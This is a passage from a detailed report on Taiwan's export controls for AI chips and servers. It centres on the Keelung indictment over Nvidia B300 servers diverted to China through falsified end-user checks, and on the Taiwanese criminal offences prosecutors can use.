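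TSMC's customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order apparently matched the Huawei part. TSMC had not knowingly sold anything to Huawei. It stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US Commerce Department. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, but BIS added it to the Entity List in January 2025. American analysts have estimated that TSMC made more than two million of these dies. The Taiwanese server case involves roughly 600 chips.

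Both cases involve a front buyer, but they call for different checks. A smuggler of finished GPUs buys a standard product and hides its destination, usually from the seller, customs or both. A foundry customer in Sophgo's position can export the dies to the place named on the shipping papers, so customs officers could open every box and find nothing wrong. Such a customer hides who owns the design. The foundry is best placed to detect this because it has the design files and months of contact with the customer, which is why BIS aimed its presumption about advanced processors at foundries.

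Smuggled Nvidia servers are ready to use and run the software that most AI developers already know. The TSMC dies that Huawei obtained still needed memory and packaging, but Huawei could use them to build and sell its own product line.

Huawei was not on Taiwan's blacklist at the time, so the buyer's identity would not have made a Taiwanese permit necessary, even in an open sale.

### Why Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC

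The ministry closed that gap on 10 June 2025, when it added 601 entities from China, Russia, Pakistan, Iran and Myanmar to the blacklist, including Huawei and SMIC. Business Recorder quotes the trade administration's official reason as "the prevention of arms proliferation and other national security considerations". This is consistent with the Lai government's conclusion that Huawei was helping the Chinese military.

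Listing the two companies together made sense because Huawei relied on SMIC to make its processors once it could no longer order openly from TSMC. A permit requirement for Huawei alone would have left Taiwanese suppliers free to sell chemicals, parts and other goods to SMIC without one.

American law already covered many of these sales, but only when the product was subject to the EAR. Taiwan's list also applies to goods with no American content or technology, and Taiwanese officials can enforce it at their own ports. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Economic Affairs updated strategic high-technology goods export entity management list*, customs inspects shipments for compliance and blocks unauthorised ones. The ministry also told exporters to investigate their customers.

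The ministry updated the list again on 9 June 2026, the same evening it responded to press reports about stricter chip controls, according to TechNews' *台灣強化高科技貨品出口管制，經濟部積極回應並更新實體清單* (2026). The list probably still has gaps. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) reports that a Taiwan-based researcher has proposed reviewing entities the United States listed before 2022, without automatically adopting every American designation. That seems sensible, since Washington lists companies for many reasons and Taiwan has to be able to defend its own choices. But the government would have to investigate each name, and a buyer could trade freely in the meantime.

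### The list revisions of 2025 and 2026

The ministry also revises its product lists. On 17 November 2025 it proposed changes to the dual-use and military lists, and the changes took effect on 11 February 2026, according to Global Trade Alert's *Update of dual-use goods and technology list and general military goods list*. An official told the Taipei Times that the ministry reviews both lists every year and gives industry 60 days to comment before it issues a final notice.

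The revisions left out AI servers and the advanced chips inside them. 自由時報's *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, still planned to add both to the list but gave no date. By February 2026 the United States had controlled these products for more than three years, and Taiwan had blacklisted the best-known Chinese company that wanted them. Whether Taiwan controlled an export of AI servers still depended on the buyer.

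### Three sales

Suppose a distributor in Taipei has an AI server that three foreign customers want to buy. American law requires a licence for all three sales, but Taiwanese law treats them differently.

**Huawei orders the server for its own laboratory.** The distributor needs a permit because Huawei is on the blacklist, even though the server is not on any product list. Officials would put the application through the longer review and could refuse it. If the distributor ships without applying, customs may stop the server, and the trade administration can fine the distributor or suspend it from trading, but the export itself carries no prison sentence.

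**A Chinese cloud company that is not on the blacklist orders it.** The distributor ordinarily needs no permit, since the buyer has a website, a data centre and a plausible use for the machine. It would need one if it learned that the company was going to help design missiles, or if a warning sign appeared, such as a freight forwarder as the final consignee. But a company that openly wants to train a language model in Shenzhen does not trigger the catch-all rule. This is the largest gap in control by buyer, because most potential customers in China fall outside the controls and have no need to deceive Taiwanese officials.

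**A new trading company in Hong Kong orders it and will resell it to Huawei.** The trader is not on the blacklist, but the distributor still needs a permit because a buyer with almost no business history is one of the eight circumstances in the notice. On paper, Taiwanese law is stricter with the unknown trader than with the established cloud company.

In practice the rule depends on the distributor. If the distributor applies for a permit, it has to name an end user, and officials can check whether that company exists and has anywhere to put a server. If it thinks the trader looks respectable and does not apply, customs can only compare an unfamiliar name with the blacklist. The resale then happens in Hong Kong, and Article 13 has no equivalent of the American re-export rules, which would still apply to the server there. A distributor that knows the server is meant for Huawei and conceals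 this on a permit application risks a fine under Article 28. If it forges documents, prosecutors can use ordinary criminal law.

Officials can blacklist the trader once they discover the resale, but by then Huawei has the server. In July 2026 the legislature's legal bureau argued that controls on goods exported by indirect routes should apply earlier, according to 台灣大紀元's *防戰略性高科技貨品繞道出口 立院法制局：管制時點應提前* (2026).

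### The curbs on South Africa

Taiwan can also quickly restrict trade with a whole country. In September 2025, it curbed chip exports to South Africa for two days because South Africa had demanded that Taiwan move its de facto embassy out of Pretoria.

The Foreign Trade Act gives the government broad powers for such cases. Under Article 5, the ministry can ban or control trade with a country on national security grounds if the cabinet approves. Article 6 lets it suspend exports when a danger to national security threatens Taiwan's economy and trade, or when international cooperation requires it. The government has a month to submit either kind of measure to the legislature for ratification, and the South African curbs ended long before any such deadline.

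These powers would be of little use against smugglers, because anyone who breaks a ban under Article 5 or 6 faces only the administrative penalties in Article 28. To make unauthorised AI server exports to China a crime, the ministry would have to add the servers to the SHTC list and declare China a restricted area for them. Article 13 lets it do both by notice, which would take about three months if it followed the timetable of the last revisions.

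The main restraint is therefore political. Taiwan's chip industry depends on foreign customers trusting that their orders will arrive, and the ban on exports to South Africa over an embassy's location gave them reason to doubt it. Foreign minister Lin Chia-lung denied wanting to use chips as a weapon, but said Taiwan would have to respond if others harmed its interests. Beijing criticised the curbs even though South Africa buys few Taiwanese chips. China is a very large customer and has many more ways to retaliate than South Africa does.

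## Checking the end user: the Keelung server case

A sale of AI servers from one Taiwanese company to another ordinarily needs no licence from BIS or permit from Taiwan's government, so officials may never hear of it. Only the companies selling the servers check the buyer. Nvidia and Super Micro had a fairly demanding procedure for these checks. Prosecutors in Keelung allege that employees of both companies helped a Taiwanese reseller pass them, and that 74 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips went to China as a result.

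### Buyer, consignee and end user

The buyer signs the contract and pays, and the consignee is the party named in the shipping papers to receive the goods. One company is often buyer, consignee and end user, but an honest sale can involve three different parties. For example, a university might order a server through a dealer and have it delivered to a data centre, where the university rents rack space and runs the server over the network. To the manufacturer, the dealer is the buyer, the data centre is the consignee and the university is the end user.

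Of the three, the end user matters most to export controls and is the hardest to verify. A bank transfer shows who paid, and a signed receipt shows who took delivery. But an end-user declaration is about future use, so there may be nothing to check it against on the day of the sale.

In the Keelung case, Albatron Technology, a Taiwanese distributor for Super Micro, bought the servers. The paperwork listed Flying Tiger Technology, a server sales company, as the end user. It gave the installation site as a data centre belonging to Chief Telecom, which rents out space for other companies' machines. According to prosecutors, the real end users were in China.

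### What the sellers required

Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) summarises the sellers' rules from the prosecutors' statement:

- The customer must be on Nvidia's list of approved buyers, or "whitelist".
- It must provide documents on the end user and the end use, which both companies verify.
- It may not resell the servers.
- For orders of more than eight servers, sales and technical staff from both companies must inspect the site.

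The Chinese wording in *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (王, 2026) puts the threshold at eight or more, but this makes no difference for an order of 130. Super Micro also looked at where a customer's money came from.

Whitelist approval applies to the company and comes before any particular order. The resale ban is a promise, and the end-use documents rely largely on what the customer says about itself. Only the inspection requires a physical check, and if it takes place before delivery, inspectors can't see the servers running and can only judge whether the site could hold and power them.

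### The people charged

The table lists the defendants in the indictment of 24 August 2026 and the part each allegedly played. Prosecutors gave only surnames, and several of the men share one.

| Defendant | Position | Allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Chang | Distribution manager, Nvidia Taiwan | Told Nvidia that the checks were complete and asked it to approve the order |
| Lin | Sales manager, Super Micro Taiwan | Gave Flying Tiger the review procedure in advance and brought in Chang |
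| Wang | Sales manager, Super Micro Taiwan | Found out about the scheme and took a share of the money |
| Lu | Chief executive, Albatron | Bought the servers for Flying Tiger and introduced a Chinese buyer |
| Tsai | Project manager, Chief Telecom | Made it appear that Flying Tiger had rented a suitable data centre |
| Chen | President, Flying Tiger | Completed the false end-user statement |
| Wang | Head of Long Wins, a trading company | Passed on details of another Chinese buyer |
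| Yu | Head of Chance See, a customs clearance company | Appears to be one of three men accused in May of falsifying an export declaration |
| Ho | Head of Quintai Electronics | Issued false invoices to hide where the money went |

Some reports count eight defendants and others nine because Ho is not charged over the exports. The Taipei Times explained that prosecutors charged eight people with breach of trust and forgery in the export case, and charged Ho in a related case about money allegedly siphoned from the distributor Albatron. Ho allegedly issued four false invoices to Lu, which took about NT$39.16 million out of the company. Lin and Lu face charges in both cases.

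Neither count includes a second man named Chen, who prosecutors believe was the real controller of Flying Tiger. The authorities were still looking for him when they announced the indictment.

### How Flying Tiger's order was approved

The most detailed account of the checks is *輝達伺服器流入中國手法曝！機房、文件全造假 9人分工騙審查* (葉, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese news site ETtoday. It begins in February 2025, when the two Chens allegedly took control of a company in Japan as a staging post for shipments to China, and then got Flying Tiger approved as a buyer. The whitelist had therefore failed months before anyone placed the order, though prosecutors have not disclosed how the Chens got the approval.

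By July 2025 the Chens had found a Chinese customer and started recruiting help. Lin allegedly supplied Super Micro's review procedure so that Flying Tiger could prepare the right documents, and contacted Chang to obtain an allocation of servers. Early reports of the case imply a price of about NT$14 million per server, so 130 would cost around NT$1.8 billion, or $57 million. Flying Tiger did not have enough money, and prosecutors say the payments came from a Chinese company. Albatron bought the servers from Super Micro and advanced some of the payment, which kept Flying Tiger's finances out of Super Micro's review.

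On 8 September 2025 Chen, the president, filled in Super Micro's end-user statement. He named Flying Tiger as the end user, said the machines would be installed in Taiwan, and promised to follow American export rules and not to export the machines to anyone under American sanctions. If the allegations are true, the group already had a buyer in China, so the statement was false when he filled it in.

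The inspection took place two days later at Chief Telecom. Chang, Lin, Lu and Chen attended, along with other employees of Nvidia and Super Micro who knew nothing of the plan. Flying Tiger presented a price quotation from Chief Telecom as though it were a lease. The space it had actually rented clearly lacked the racks, electricity and bandwidth for 130 servers, and the people who knew this allegedly kept quiet. (葉 also places Wang of Long Wins at the inspection. That is hard to square with Focus Taiwan's account, in which he learned about the servers only during the second transaction.)

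Prosecutors allege that the inspection was staged, although the data centre was real and some of the inspectors were honest. Chang then emailed senior people at Nvidia to say the verification was done and ask for approval. Super Micro agreed to sell all 130 servers.

### Three transactions, 130 servers

The first transaction was for only two servers. The original customer could not pay, so Lu allegedly introduced another buyer in China.

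The second order was for 64 servers. Mirror Weekly, a Taiwanese magazine, reported that they went to Chief Telecom in March 2026 and stayed there temporarily, as if the data centre were their final destination. Wang of Super Micro had told Wang of Long Wins about the servers, and the trader gave Lu details of another Chinese buyer. The Chens allegedly gave Super Micro's Taiwan branch another false statement to get the servers released.

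At this time, Wang, a colleague at Super Micro, hinted to Lin that he knew the servers were going to China. Prosecutors say Lin agreed to give him a share of the money to keep the scheme secret.

The third transaction was for another 64. Eight left through Japan and Hong Kong before the authorities stopped the rest.

| Transaction | Servers | To China through Indonesia or directly | To China through Japan and Hong Kong | Held in Taiwan |
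|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 64 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 64 | 0 | 8 | 56 |
| Total | 130 | 66 | 8 | 56 |

The 66 servers from the first two transactions left in three batches. Fifty went through Indonesia, and the other 16 went straight to China.

Prosecutors put the fugitive Chen's illicit gains at $21,205,531, or about $287,000 for each of the 74 servers. This sum must be closer to profit than to the full sale price, since each server cost more than that in Taiwan, though some English reports call it "proceeds". The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) gives the price of a B300 server in China as around $1 million, close to double the American price, which would allow a profit of this size even after several middlemen had taken a cut.

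### The investigation from May to August 2026

The case began by accident when the Coast Guard came across the servers during a drug investigation, according to 三立新聞網's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億*. The Taipei Times instead credits customs officials, who noticed irregularities in the shipment to Japan and stopped it. Both accounts may be right, since a tip from one investigation could have led to closer checks at the port. Neither credits the sellers' own controls with the discovery.

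In the first searches, on 20 May, investigators seized 50 servers, NT$9 million in cash, account books, phones and luxury cars. The next day the Keelung District Court approved the detention of three men surnamed You, Wang and Chen, and barred them from contact with anyone outside. Focus Taiwan reported that the court considered them likely to flee, tamper with evidence or coordinate their stories. "You" and "Yu" are two spellings of the same Chinese surname, so the three appear to be the customs agent, the trader and Flying Tiger's president.

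At that stage the case appeared to be about false export declarations by a few small companies. In the second round of searches, on 29 June, investigators went to Super Micro's Taiwan office, Albatron and Chief Telecom. They questioned six people, and early the next morning prosecutors asked the court to detain three of them, according to 王 (2026), in *輝達晶片伺服器銷中港澳 檢搜美超微等3公司聲押3人*. The detention of Chang of Nvidia in late July brought the number in custody to seven. The Next Web described the indictment that followed on 24 August as the first known criminal case against an Nvidia employee over AI chip smuggling.

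Some details of the case changed between May and August. Prosecutors first said that more than ten servers had reached Hong Kong through a third place, but the indictment lists eight. Early Taiwanese reports also called the chips GB300s, a version that Nvidia combines with its own central processor, but the indictment lists them as B300s.

The most confusing change is from 50 seized servers to 56. 彌勒熊電影UDN (2026), in *涉走私輝達GB300至中港澳 美超微、青雲、是方電訊遭檢方搜索*, a blog's repost of a June news report, says that the 50 were in Keelung warehouses and elsewhere and had not left Taiwan. They must therefore be among the 56 from the third transaction, not the 50 that went through Indonesia, although the numbers match. One day's searches found 50, and the total three months later was 56, so the authorities probably found or stopped six more in between. Reports of the indictment do not explain the difference.

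### What would have exposed the claim

The simplest test is whether the site has enough electricity for the servers. Nvidia rates its own eight-chip B300 server at about 14 kilowatts (kW), so 130 similar machines at full load would need about 1,800 kW, not counting cooling. Mirror Weekly reported that Chief Telecom's quotation originally listed an estimated 100 kW, enough for seven servers. Lin allegedly changed the figure to 1,300 kW before the document went to Chang.

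The altered figure comes to exactly 10 kW per server, still too low for B300s at full load. An engineer who compared the quotation with the specifications might have questioned the figure without knowing anyone had changed it. Asking Chief Telecom for the original quotation would have revealed the change, provided the request went to someone other than Tsai.

Checking the floor space would have led to a similar conclusion. Super Micro's air-cooled B300 server is eight rack units high, so a standard 42-unit rack holds five at most, and 130 servers need at least 26 racks. Five servers draw 70 kW, far more than an ordinary data centre supplies to one rack, so the number of racks needed would be considerably higher. The inspectors could have counted Flying Tiger's rented racks in a few minutes.

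A company that meant to operate 1,040 of Nvidia's best chips would also need customers for them or a large computing project of its own, as well as engineers and a signed lease. Flying Tiger sold servers. That doesn't prove anything, since resellers sometimes start renting out computing power, but a quotation in place of a lease should have been enough to hold up an order worth tens of millions of dollars.

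A visit after delivery would not have been a conclusive check. If Mirror Weekly's account is correct, an inspector who came to Chief Telecom at the right moment in March 2026 would have found 64 servers there. Monthly electricity readings would be harder to fake, because 64 busy B300 servers draw about 900 kW around the clock, while servers in storage draw almost nothing.

All these tests need someone independent to carry them out. Nvidia and Super Micro each had an employee at the inspection who could have caught the other's in a lie, and Chief Telecom could have contradicted both. Prosecutors say that Chang, Lin and Tsai were working together. Few procedures would work against such collusion, but letting sales staff report on whether a sale should go ahead was still a weakness.

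Nvidia has since removed more than half of its Asian customers from the whitelist, according to The Next Web. That leaves fewer companies to watch, but employees could still vouch falsely for one that remains.

### Replies and the state of the case

Prosecutors have charged neither Nvidia nor Super Micro. They describe both companies' internal controls as rigorous and say the defendants deceived the companies, which matters for the breach of trust charges. Nvidia spokesperson Patrick Rutherford said the company would work with the Taiwanese authorities to help resolve the allegations quickly.

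In a written statement, which PBS carried in an Associated Press report, Super Micro attributed the arrests of two former employees to its cooperation with the authorities. SUN MEDIA, a Taiwanese business news service, reported that the company also said it was not a target of the investigation. It added that Super Micro had dismissed the staff involved and that the company's internal inquiry had cleared its current senior officers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly criticised Super Micro's compliance programme before prosecutors charged an Nvidia manager.

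According to DigiTimes, Chief Telecom said after the June search that it only provides data centre space and has no right to interfere with customers' equipment. That is a normal position for such a business, but it does not address the allegation against Tsai, which concerns the company's own quotation and what he let others believe about it.

Ho and Lu have confessed in full and cooperated. Prosecutors asked the court to treat them leniently but want the maximum sentence of five years for Chang and three others. They say Chang hid that Flying Tiger was short of money and that a Chinese company was paying, gave evasive answers about the order, and tried to shift the blame. Chang's own account has not been made public, and Bloomberg had been unable to contact him since his detention.

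After the indictment, investigators continued to look for further accomplices and for any involvement by Chinese officials, according to 三立新聞網's *輝達、美超微台灣高層涉盜賣高階伺服器 中國背後主導3藏鏡人現形* in early September. The report identified the alleged buyers as a Chinese company called Leading and a Shanghai company, 元浠. By early December 2026 there were no reports of a verdict.

### Nvidia's review of its shipments in Taiwan

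On 4 December 2026 Nvidia disclosed that it was re-evaluating some shipments of controlled products in Taiwan to check that they complied with American rules. The disclosure was in a notice to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Nvidia's quarterly report would be late (Stan, 2026, *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers*). The reported wording does not include the number of shipments under review or show whether any are connected to the Keelung defendants.

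In the same notice, Nvidia described weaknesses in its controls over financial reporting and admitted that "senior management failed to set an appropriate tone" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*). According to *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* (Second Order by TKN, 2026), senior managers had not disclosed relationships as the conflict-of-interest policy required, and staff had not escalated reports from the company's hotline. The board is investigating Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and whether anyone broke export control rules.

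Financial controls differ from end-user checks, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the hotline reports concerned Taiwan. Still, a company that relies on its staff to notice a false end user also needs a way for them to report their suspicions to someone who can stop the sale.

The Financial Times then reported that Nvidia had asked Taiwanese server makers to pause shipments. NOWnews, a Taiwanese news site, named Compal and Asus among them and said that even approved orders would need another review. Both companies replied through the stock exchange that their operations were normal and they followed export control rules. Asus added that its server deliveries were continuing under the applicable rules, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Reviews Shipments Involving Taiwan as Server Makers Report Operations* (2026).

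These replies do not quite contradict the report. A large manufacturer can truthfully call its operations normal while some orders wait for another check, and neither company's reported statement said whether Nvidia had made such a request. Taiwan's main share index fell 5.1% on 7 December, its first trading day after the filing, so investors evidently took the news seriously.

Separately from the request in Taiwan, Nvidia reportedly told manufacturing partners in November to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) linked that halt to the American licence requirement that had taken effect the week before. That rule does not list Taiwan. If Nvidia is holding back orders there, it is checking sales that would ordinarily need no American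 licence, the kind Flying Tiger claimed to be making.

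## What Taiwan can prosecute when the export itself is not a crime

Article 1 of Taiwan's Criminal Code allows punishment only for conduct that Taiwanese law expressly made an offence at the time. The Export Administration Regulations are American law, so a Taiwanese judge cannot convict anyone of breaking them. Prosecutors have to use local laws instead, whose requirements the Taipei Times described as potentially harder to meet.

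American export rules can still matter as facts in a Taiwanese trial. Nvidia and Super Micro built their customer checks around those rules, and Flying Tiger promised in writing to follow them. A prosecutor can therefore argue that an employee betrayed the company, or that a customer lied to it, without asking the court to apply American law. In May 2026, Keelung prosecutors said the suspects knew about the American restrictions and went ahead for "huge profits", according to the Associated Press (2026). That knowledge helps explain why somebody would lie about a server's destination, although it is not an element of forgery or breach of trust.

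### The offences

Reports of the Keelung indictment name the offences but not the articles. The table gives the provisions that fit best.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Whom the law protects | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forging or altering a private document (Criminal Code, Article 210) | The defendant made a document in someone else's name without authority, or altered someone else's document, in a way that could cause harm | The public, which relies on documents, and anyone the document could harm | 5 years |
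| False entry in a business document (Criminal Code, Article 215) | The defendant knowingly put something false in a document made in the course of their work, in a way that could cause harm | The same | 3 years |
| Breach of trust (Criminal Code, Article 342) | The defendant managed another's affairs and broke that duty, meaning to gain unlawfully or do harm, and caused a loss | The person or company whose affairs the defendant managed | 5 years |
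| Aggravated breach of trust (Securities and Exchange Act, Article 171) | A director, supervisor or manager of a company that issues securities broke their duties or took its assets, for gain, and cost it at least NT$5 million | The company and, indirectly, its investors | 10 years, with a minimum of 3; more if the gain reaches NT$100 million |

Knowingly using a forged or false document carries the same penalty as making it.

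Under Article 210 of Taiwanese law, forgery means deception about who wrote a document, so a person who signs a lie in their own name has not committed it. Flying Tiger's end-user statement came from Flying Tiger, so it fits better under Article 215, which carries a maximum of three years in prison. A customs agent's false export declaration fits there too. If Lin, the Super Micro sales manager, raised the power figure in the data centre quotation without Chief Telecom's authority, he altered somebody else's document and could face five years under Article 210.

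The Securities and Exchange Act charge concerns money that Lin, Lu and Ho allegedly drained from Albatron, not the exports, according to 三立新聞網's *輝達資深經理、美超微內鬼助攻！非法轉賣B300伺服器到中國起訴9人* (2026). The Taipei Exchange, where Albatron's shares trade, separately fined the company NT$1 million for serious failings in its sales and purchasing controls, 三立新聞網 reported. Nvidia's and Super Micro's Taiwanese branches do not issue securities in Taiwan, so prosecutors had to use ordinary breach of trust for the servers. As a result, the charge over about $1.2 million in allegedly false invoices has a minimum sentence of three years in prison, but the charge over sending 74 AI servers to China has no comparable minimum. Lu and Ho confessed, so they could get less than three years if they also hand over any proceeds.

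Lin and Ho were not managers of Albatron, and several defendants in the server case worked for neither Nvidia nor Super Micro. Under Article 31 of the Criminal Code, people who take part in an offence that depends on somebody's position count as co-offenders even if they do not hold that position, although the court may reduce their sentences.

### The argument for breach of trust

To convict the Nvidia and Super Micro employees of breach of trust, prosecutors have to establish four things:

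1. The employees were managing their employers' affairs.
2. They broke their duties by helping an order through checks that it should have failed.
3. They meant to gain unlawfully, for themselves or for somebody else, or to harm their employers.
4. Their employers suffered a loss as a result.

**Managing the company's affairs.** Chang, the Nvidia manager, could reply that he only passed on information and that his superiors made the decision. That could help him because the offence is arguably meant for people with some discretion over their employer's property. But according to 王, prosecutors call him the core figure in getting the servers released. His superiors apparently approved the order because he told them the checks were complete. A court could reasonably treat that as managing Nvidia's affairs.

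The defence can argue that nobody had a legal duty to prevent the export, because Taiwanese law did not forbid it. This argument is weak, because an employer can set stricter rules than the law does. SUN MEDIA reported that, according to prosecutors, the employees were fully aware of both companies' controls on sales to China. A better defence would be to show that senior managers knew where the servers were going and wanted the sale anyway, since an employee who carries out the company's real wishes has not betrayed it. The prosecutors' description of the companies' controls as rigorous matters because it would count against that defence.

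Prosecutors must show that a defendant **intended an unlawful gain**, but the gain can be for somebody else, so they do not have to show that every defendant was paid. Defendants can point out that salespeople normally earn money by closing sales, and that the resale profit came from a trade that was not a crime in Taiwan. But secret payments are hard to explain as commission, especially the share that Wang of Super Micro allegedly took for keeping quiet.

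The prosecution's case looks weakest on whether the alleged betrayal caused a loss. If Super Micro received the full price for all 130 servers, it made a profit on them and was, on paper, better off. Nvidia's loss is even harder to identify, because it sells chips to Super Micro and would presumably have been paid for these whoever bought the servers.

Prosecutors can answer that the sale exposed both companies to American penalties and the cost of investigations. Article 342 covers loss to "property or other interests", and courts require an actual loss but not an exact figure. The defence can argue that the risk of penalties is not an actual loss until they are imposed. Many lawyers also read "other interests" as economic interests, and on that reading damage to a company's reputation would not be enough by itself.

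Full payment might not prevent a conviction. Article 342 also punishes attempts, so a court that found intent but no loss could convict the defendant of an attempt and reduce the sentence. Prosecutors could also still charge the document offences, which require only that the document *could* cause harm. But those offences would not cover a person who visited the data centre, saw that it could not power 130 servers and kept quiet, because that person betrayed an employer without forging anything.

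Actual sentences may be well below the maximum. The head of a small technology company had false seals engraved, stamped them on documents and used the documents to deceive a business partner. The Hsinchu District Court (臺灣新竹地方法院) sentenced him to 22 months for using forged documents and ordered the confiscation of $720,000 in proceeds. For a smuggler, confiscation could be a heavier penalty than prison, and Taiwanese courts can confiscate criminal proceeds even when the offender has fled. In the Keelung case, they would first have to find that the money came from forgery or breach of trust rather than from a resale that was not a crime in Taiwan.

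Prosecutors are in a stronger position when the legislature has created an offence for the specific conduct. In April 2026 a court sentenced a Tokyo Electron engineer to ten years for stealing TSMC's data, according to the Taipei Times. Prosecutors are seeking half that for Chang.

### Three sales that test the approach

Suppose a distributor in Taipei owns an AI server and has made no promises about it. If it sells the server to a Shenzhen company that is not on Taiwan's blacklist, and writes "Shenzhen" on every document, prosecutors have nothing to charge. The documents are true, and the distributor has not breached anyone's trust.

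Suppose the distributor promised Super Micro that it would keep the server in Taiwan. If it meant to keep that promise and later changed its mind, Super Micro can sue for breach of contract. If it planned the export from the start, its end-user statement was false, and prosecutors could try charging it under Article 215 or with fraud, even if it later told customs the truth.

Suppose a family owns a small server maker, every shareholder agrees to sell ten machines to a buyer in Shenzhen, and the manager ships them with truthful paperwork. If the sale made money, breach of trust would be very hard to prove. A prosecutor could argue that the company is legally separate from its owners, which might matter if the deal ruined the company and left creditors unpaid.

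If the family tells its customs agent to write "Osaka" instead, the false declaration is an offence even if the shareholders agreed to it, because they cannot consent on behalf of the public. Breach of trust is therefore most useful against dishonest employees of a company that wants to obey American rules, and much less useful when the owners and managers all want to smuggle, which is arguably the worse case.

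If an honest distributor checks a Malaysian data centre, declares the shipment correctly and delivers it, the distributor commits no Taiwanese offence when the data centre sells the server to a buyer in Shenzhen six months later. The Malaysian company acted abroad, where Taiwan's Criminal Code applies to foreigners only in limited circumstances. If its managers had lied to the distributor from the beginning, Taiwanese prosecutors could argue that the deception took effect in Taiwan, but they would still need to get custody of the managers.

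The original sale may now need an American licence, but shipping without one would still not be a crime in Taiwan.

### The military-grade chips in New Taipei

In October 2026 prosecutors in New Taipei announced charges against ten people over chips other than AI chips. The Taiwanese defendants allegedly bought high-speed parts from the American companies Texas Instruments and Analog Devices and resold them to Hong Kong. The parts can be used in radar receivers, electronic reconnaissance equipment and jammers. Most of the scheme predates the American controls on AI chips.

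The main defendant, Chen Chien-hsiung, learned while working in sales for a chip distributor that both manufacturers had approved the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology, Taiwan's main weapons developer, as an end user. According to *涉冒名中科院進口軍用晶片轉賣中港 10人獲利逾3億遭起訴* (曹, 2026), he and others began in 2017 to name the institute as end user on purchase statements and stamp them with forged seals of its departments. They then allegedly repackaged imported chips made in the Philippines, South Korea and Singapore as "Made in Taiwan" and sent them to Hong Kong, in some cases to Chinese-controlled companies. Prosecutors put the profit at more than NT$300 million (about $9.4 million).

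The defendants also changed the chips' model numbers. Tai Chih-yen, a researcher at the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, said in *冒名中科院購軍工晶片銷中 10業者牟利逾3億元遭起訴* (陳, 2026) that this let them pass the chips off as products that Taiwanese companies may lawfully export to China.

These chips were already on Taiwan's list of strategic high-tech commodities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan indicts 10 for smuggling US military-grade chips to China*, which cites the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Yet the reported charges are fraud and forgery under the Criminal Code and money laundering under the Money Laundering Control Act, with none under the Foreign Trade Act. This is probably because China is a "restricted area" under the Foreign Trade Act only for certain chipmaking machines, so exporting these chips there without a permit carries no prison sentence.

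The forgery charge is much simpler in this case than in Keelung, where Flying Tiger mostly lied in its own name. Here the defendants allegedly used the name and seals of an institute that knew nothing about the orders, which is the kind of forgery Article 210 is meant to punish.

A fraud charge also makes it easier for prosecutors to answer the defence that the seller was paid. Fraud requires a deception that leads the victim to hand over property, and Taiwanese courts have often treated the handover itself as the loss, although some scholars want proof that the victim ended up poorer. 曹 reports that the manufacturers refuse delivery if the declared end user is a customer in China, so Texas Instruments handed over chips it would otherwise have kept, regardless of what it was paid. Keelung prosecutors could arguably have made the same case about Super Micro, but breach of trust more directly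 describes what the companies' own employees allegedly did.

New Taipei prosecutors are seeking ten years for Chen and one to eight years for the others. Ordinary fraud carries at most five years, so they must be relying on several counts together or on a heavier offence. A heavier offence would most likely be money laundering, which carries three to ten years when the sum is NT$100 million or more.

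### What American prosecutors can do about suspects in Taiwan

American prosecutors can charge someone in Taiwan with the export itself, but getting that person to court is difficult. On 8 December 2026 the US Justice Department announced charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman. He is accused of using his own company as a front to buy Super Micro servers for the Singapore company Megaspeed and for Chinese customers, according to *涉為Megaspeed掩護走私輝達晶片 中國商人遭美追加起訴* (洪, 2026). Prosecutors added him to a case they had opened in March against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang Chang (not the Chang who worked for Nvidia), a sales manager at its Taiwan branch. The servers were worth more than $2.5 billion, according to *美司法部起訴中國籍商人邵書偉 涉助Megaspeed轉運25億美元輝達伺服器* (品傳媒, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Neither Chang nor Shao is in custody.

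Although there is no extradition treaty, Taiwan's Extradition Act allows the government to surrender suspects, but generally only for conduct that is also a crime in Taiwan. The government must refuse if the suspect is a Taiwanese citizen. Taiwan's planned export offence would help meet the requirement that the conduct be a crime there, but it would not lift the ban on extraditing citizens.

American prosecutors can wait for a suspect to leave Taiwan. A US arrest warrant has no effect there, but it may in a country that has an extradition treaty with the United States. Even then, an arrest may not lead to a trial. In 2018 Canadian police arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at Vancouver airport at the request of the United States. She fought extradition for almost three years and then went home after a deal with American prosecutors.

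US authorities can also try to seize the proceeds. Dollar payments between foreign companies often pass through American banks, and US courts can order the forfeiture of criminal proceeds within their reach without convicting anyone. BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a person from taking part in trade in goods subject to American export rules and could end the career of a sales manager in the server industry.

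The most practical course may be to help Taiwan's prosecutors with their own case. The breach of trust charges depend on whether senior managers at Nvidia and Super Micro believed the servers would stay in Taiwan. Under the 2002 legal assistance agreement, prosecutors in Keelung could ask for emails and testimony from the companies' American headquarters, which could help settle that question. American investigators can request bank records and witness statements from Taiwan in return.

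A trial in Taiwan would not protect a defendant from prosecution in the United States, because the US constitutional ban on trying someone twice for the same offence does not cover foreign verdicts. If a court in Keelung acquitted a defendant because Super Micro had been paid in full, American prosecutors could still charge that person over the export, and the payment would not be a defence.

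## Control by product: Taiwan's plan to license AI chips and servers

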